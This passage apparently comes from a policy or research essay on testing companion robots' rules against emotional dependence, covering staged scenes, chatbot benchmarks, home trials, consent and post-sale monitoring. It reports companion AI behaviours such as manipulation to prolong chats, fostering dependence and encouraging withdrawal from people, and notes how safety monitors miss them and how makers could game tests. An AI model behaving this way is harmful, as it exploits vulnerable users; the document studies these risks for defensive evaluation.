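A maker could aim to reduce attachment itself, emotional dependence, or the harm people suffer when they lose the robot. A design can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. For example, an offline mode might spare Walter a painful loss but leave him just as attached.

Attachment is the weakest target because lowering it may take away something that helps, and the easiest way to lower it is to make the robot dull. Measures of attachment can also move in opposite directions. In the month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, their sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week. A score that averaged the two would have shown almost no change.

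Dependence is a better main target because it includes harm by definition. Hours of use are a poor measure of it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, treats dependence as a matter of both frequent use and "what became secondary to it". Two hours with the robot on an evening when Walter would otherwise watch television may do him no harm, but twenty minutes could be a problem if he ignores a call from his daughter so he can finish the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues similarly look for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's own judgement, rather than trying to decide how much emotional support is too much.

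Harm from separation needs a separate target, because even a user who is not dependent on the robot may suffer if it suddenly disappears. The goodnight and friendship rules mainly address dependence, while the closure rule mainly addresses this harm. Researchers should still record attachment, because it may help explain why a rule worked or failed.

### Staging scenes in a household

Testers could furnish a small flat and hire actors to play the user. In one scene, an actor with a walking stick says goodnight, gets up and heads for the bedroom. In others, she leaves without a word, or cries and pushes the robot's arm away. A visitor might arrive while the robot is talking. The actors should vary their wording and accents. Testers should also load the robot with several months of invented conversations beforehand, because a robot that behaves well with a stranger may behave differently with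 someone it has a history with.

Raters can score speech from a transcript, but they need video to judge the robot's sounds and posture. Sensors can record how close the robot came, whether it stood in the doorway and how long it took to move. Some of these limits don't depend on a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for humanoids, points out that a simple monitor can enforce a fixed threshold, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. A similar monitor could keep a robot out of doorways. Deciding whether a remark amounts to a plea takes judgement, and a language model may be too cautious or not cautious enough. Testers should concentrate their repeated scenes on those judgements.

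Touch is harder to score because the same movement can help or intrude. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer robot touch that assists or guides them over touch meant to show feeling, and that appropriate touch varies with culture. Raters should therefore record who started the contact, what it was for, whether the robot asked and how quickly it let go. If they didn't record the purpose, they would count a steadying hand on the stairs against the robot as much as an unwanted hug.

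Language models could do some of the rating cheaply, but they shouldn't do all of it. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, a 2026 paper on robots that fill in questionnaires about their own conversations, found that language models gave valid ratings of engagement but not of comfort or strangeness, a failure that appeared in five models. A touch test should detect when a robot makes its owner uneasy, so people need to watch those scenes.

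### What chatbot tests can and can't show

Testers can build on several existing benchmarks that put companion chatbots through scripted situations. These are cheap enough to run on a robot's language model before booking a flat for trials with the robot itself.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen et al., 2025) describes 100 prompts written to test a safety system called SHIELD. Ninety covered five kinds of risk: over-attachment, crossed boundaries, abusive roleplay, manipulation to prolong a chat, and encouragement to withdraw from people. The other ten were ordinary technical questions. Five language models each answered every prompt once, and a psychotherapist on the team judged 10% to 16% of the replies concerning, depending on the model.

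SHIELD is a second language model that reads each exchange and adds a warning when it detects a problem. With SHIELD running, the share of concerning replies that reached users without a warning fell to between 3% and 8%. It caught 59% of the concerning replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones. The results depended heavily on which model did the checking, and Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety, caught none of the concerning replies.

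A single exchange can't show whether a companion keeps pleading after a user has said goodnight twice. With one judge, the score also reflects one clinician's view of a healthy relationship. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations. A language model trained on real users' messages plays 500 different people, each of whom talks to 28 chatbots for 20 turns. Each simulated user has things to reveal at three levels of depth, and reveals more only if the chatbot responds well. For example, a woman who is frightened of getting married says more if the chatbot recognises that she fears losing control of her life, but closes up if it cheerfully tells her that everyone feels that way.

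Three language models score the chatbot from 1 to 10 on abilities such as recognising emotion, challenging the user tactfully and keeping boundaries. The benchmark also deducts points for 18 faults. One of the most serious combines promising too much with fostering dependence, and it was the leading fault in that group. But the main ranking leaves out the deductions, so a robot maker should look at the separate list of faults rather than its model's rank.

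CompanionBench also rewards some behavior that an attachment limit might restrict. It marks a chatbot down for deflecting admiration with "I'm just an AI" and for mentioning unprompted that it is an AI. A robot that gives regular reminders, as New York's law requires, could lose points. The benchmark also counts deeper disclosure as a success, whereas Kirk and colleagues treat comfort with disclosing personal information as a marker of attachment. Liu and colleagues themselves write that "a high score is no safety warrant", and a maker can't use one as evidence that its robot limits attachment.

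*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these tests. It turns expert concerns into 809 specific behaviours that a judge can mark as present or absent in a six-turn conversation. Ten leading models avoided the harmful behaviours in only 53.1% of evaluations. When outside experts reviewed a sample, most of them agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. That is good enough for comparing models, but with about one verdict in six open to dispute, people should review any failure that would keep a robot off the market.

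All three tests score only text, so a robot could say "Sleep well", get full marks and then follow Walter down the hall. The tests also examine a language model mostly by itself, while a robot's behaviour depends on the maker's instructions, its memory of the owner and its motors. Their users are simulated, so even a perfect score can't show that anyone became less dependent.

### A trial in people's homes

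To test a limit on attachment, researchers could randomly give people one of two versions of the same robot. One would be the version on sale, and the other would have the same body, voice and memory but follow rules meant to limit attachment. Participants would know that the trial compares two styles of behaviour, but not which one their robot had. A six-month trial would give the novelty time to fade.

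| When | What researchers record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The month before | Loneliness, sleep, and visits and calls with other people | A starting point, which the Japanese removal study lacked |
| Every month of use | The same measures, plus dependence and attachment | Showing whether dependence grows, and when |
| During any breakdown | Mood that day, compared with ordinary days | Distress at losing the robot |
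| For three months after a robot leaves | Loneliness, sleep and contact with people | Showing whether users return to their starting point or end up worse off |

The trial has to test whether dependence falls and whether users keep the benefit. Researchers should choose one main measure for each question before they start, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best.

For the first question, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

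n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a difference of 0.4, the trial needs about 98 people per group.

The second question needs a different kind of test, in which researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and test whether the true loss is probably smaller. With a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, a one-sided significance level of 2.5% and no real difference between the robots, the same formula gives about 175 people per group.

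The trial needs the larger of the two sample sizes, 175 people in each group. This raises the chance of detecting the fall in dependence to about 96%, but the chance of showing that the benefit is kept is still 80%. The chance of succeeding on both could be as low as 76%.

A trial in care homes would need more participants than a trial of people living separately. Residents of one home share staff and routines, so their results tend to be alike and each one adds less information. If researchers assign whole homes to one version of the robot, with ten residents in each home and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, they need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, times as many participants.

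| What the trial should show | People per group, living separately | People per group, in care homes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence falls by 0.4 standard deviations | 98 | 142 |
| Loneliness is no worse, within a margin of 0.3 | 175 | 254 |
| Loneliness is no worse, within a margin of 0.15 | 698 | 1,012 |

These numbers don't account for dropouts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the month. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 197 people per group to finish with 175, and more people would probably drop out over six months with a robot.

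The last row of the table is there because a margin of 0.3 may be too generous. In the BOCCO emo trial, the robot lowered loneliness by 3.1 points more than having no robot did. If the standard deviation of loneliness scores were 10 points, a margin of 0.3 would be 3 points. A pass would then rule out only the loss of nearly all of a benefit that size, and the limited robot could still have lost half of it. Halving the margin would rule out losing half, but would require four times as many people.

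A fall in dependence of 0.4 standard deviations may also be optimistic. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the 2.7-point drop in reliance on Kirk and colleagues' colder chatbots would be about 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 1,300 people per group to detect that reliably. A limited robot might have a larger effect over six months than a colder chatbot had over one month, but a pilot study should check this before anyone plans a trial around it.

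Even with 175 people per group, the trial would be nearly five times the size of the BOCCO emo trial. Several makers could share the cost by testing the same rules on their own robots. They could also save money by testing only rules that have already passed the staged scenes.

A third group without a robot would be worth the expense. If the standard robot doesn't make people less lonely, the limited one could match its results without reducing loneliness either. Researchers could offer this group robots when the study ends.

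Testing all the rules together would show whether the package works, but not which rule caused the effect. If the package lowered dependence but made people lonelier, the maker would want to know whether the friendship rule caused the loneliness before dropping the goodnight rule as well. Researchers could test this by having the robots in some homes follow only one of the two rules, but that would require an even larger trial.

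### Consent, and taking robots away

The surest way to measure separation distress is to take the robot away, but this is also the part of the trial most likely to hurt someone. Khan and Blagrove observe that as the scientific value of removing the robot rises, so do the ethical concerns. Removing it after a week is nearly harmless but shows very little, while removing it after a year would show a great deal because people may have come to rely on it by then.

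Consent at the start of the trial isn't enough, because when Walter signs the form, he has no tie to the robot and can't know what losing it would be like. Khan and Blagrove therefore want researchers to ask again before any separation. Walter should be able to refuse the separation and stay in the rest of the trial. Researchers should report how many people refuse, since a large number would itself be a finding.

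Khan and Blagrove's advice against staged removals also covers older adults who need assistance. Vulnerable users are among the most likely to depend on a robot and the least able to cope when it is removed. A resident whose care home assigned her the robot is also badly placed to object when staff take it away. Older people are the main market for companion robots, so researchers shouldn't run this test on the people whose distress matters most.

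Most of the trial doesn't require taking people's robots away, however. Researchers can measure dependence and loneliness while people still have their robots, and let them keep them afterwards, with the maker paying for the servers for an agreed period. Healthy adults who aren't in a vulnerable group could volunteer for a short planned interruption. For everyone else, researchers can study the interruptions caused by unplanned breakdowns.

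An unplanned outage, such as a day-long failure of the maker's servers, is useful in a randomised trial because it stops both versions of the robot at the same moment. Any difference between the groups' reactions then probably comes from how the robots had behaved. Researchers could send a few questions during the outage and the same questions on ordinary days. They should ask whether people missed the company or were annoyed at a fault. They should exclude homes where the internet connection failed, since those people may also have lost their video calls. A short outage can't show how people would react to losing the robot permanently.

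Software updates can also act as a kind of separation. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wanted "the familiar character back" after an update changed a companion's personality. A maker already planning an update could send it to randomly chosen homes a few weeks early and compare them with the rest, if the owners have agreed to take part. But a company that stages an outage or alters a robot's character to study the reaction is running an experiment, and it needs consent even if it calls the change maintenance.

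Every trial also needs a plan for its end. Khan and Blagrove object that researchers often treat collecting the equipment as routine, even though it forces an attached user into a separation that nobody is monitoring. Researchers could agree a collection date with each person, arrange some other regular contact, and check on them over the following weeks. To decide when to return a robot to its user, they could use the warning signs that Meng and colleagues gave to parents, such as lasting trouble with sleep.

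### Monitoring after sale

A robot that passes every test may later behave differently, because its maker can replace its language model remotely. Makers should therefore repeat the staged conversations before releasing each major update, and repeat the household scenes if the update affects movement or touch.

Automatic detectors could flag concerning messages in real conversations, but false alarms are a serious problem. In SHIELD's test, about 13% of the replies were concerning, and 63% of its warnings were correct. If only 1% of a robot's replies at home were concerning, the same accuracy would make only about one warning in ten correct. The same problem applies to the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested on users' messages. One message in five in their test sets showed the behaviour being detected, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set of conversations showed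 emotional dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and build up rather than on isolated signs. If Walter says once that the robot is the only one who listens, the robot should follow the friendship rule and do nothing more. If he says so every week and has stopped mentioning his daughter, it could ask whether he would like someone to call him.

Conversation logs don't record what happens in the rest of a user's life. A regulator could require makers to pay for an independent survey of a few hundred randomly chosen owners each year, covering sleep, loneliness and contact with other people. The survey should include people who have returned or abandoned their robots, because the owners who remain may be the most satisfied or the most dependent. The survey would have no control group, so a bad result would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that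 the robot caused the problem.

### How could makers game the tests?

Any measure that affects sales will tempt makers to improve the score without helping anyone. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a safety system to halve inappropriate replies while preserving 90% of acceptable ones. A company could meet the first condition by cutting its companion's rate of inappropriate replies from 40% to 20%, while one that went from 4% to 3% would fail despite having a far safer product. A fixed ceiling on the rate of inappropriate replies would avoid this.

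| Measure | How a maker could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scenes | Train the robot on the published scripts | Keep some scenes secret, and test robots bought from a shop |
| Hours of use | Move conversations to a phone app | Count all the maker's products together, and don't rely on hours |
| Attachment or dependence scores | Make the robot dull, or have it ask the questions itself | Require proof that the benefit is kept, and use independent interviewers |
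| Contact with other people | Have the robot place calls that last a few seconds | Ask users and relatives about real conversations and visits |
| Distress during an outage | Question people days later, or survey only light users | Fix the timing in advance and choose owners at random |
| Loneliness no worse than with the standard robot | Compare the limited robot with an unhelpful one, or widen the margin afterwards | Use the version on sale, and register the margin before the trial |

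Outsiders can't check a test that is kept secret. Ben-Zion and colleagues kept their prompts out of their public files so that future language models wouldn't learn them. Liu and colleagues plan to release all their simulated users and suggest using the scores to train companions, which could produce better companions but would make CompanionBench less useful as a test. A regulator could publish the rules and a set of practice scenes, and write new scenes for each round of testing.

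A company could also use these methods to increase attachment. Khan and Blagrove warn that criteria for detecting attachment can also serve as a guide to creating it. A home trial that compares versions of a robot would show which ones keep Walter at home as well as which leave him free to go to lunch, so regulators should see the results for every version a maker tests, including those it decides not to sell.
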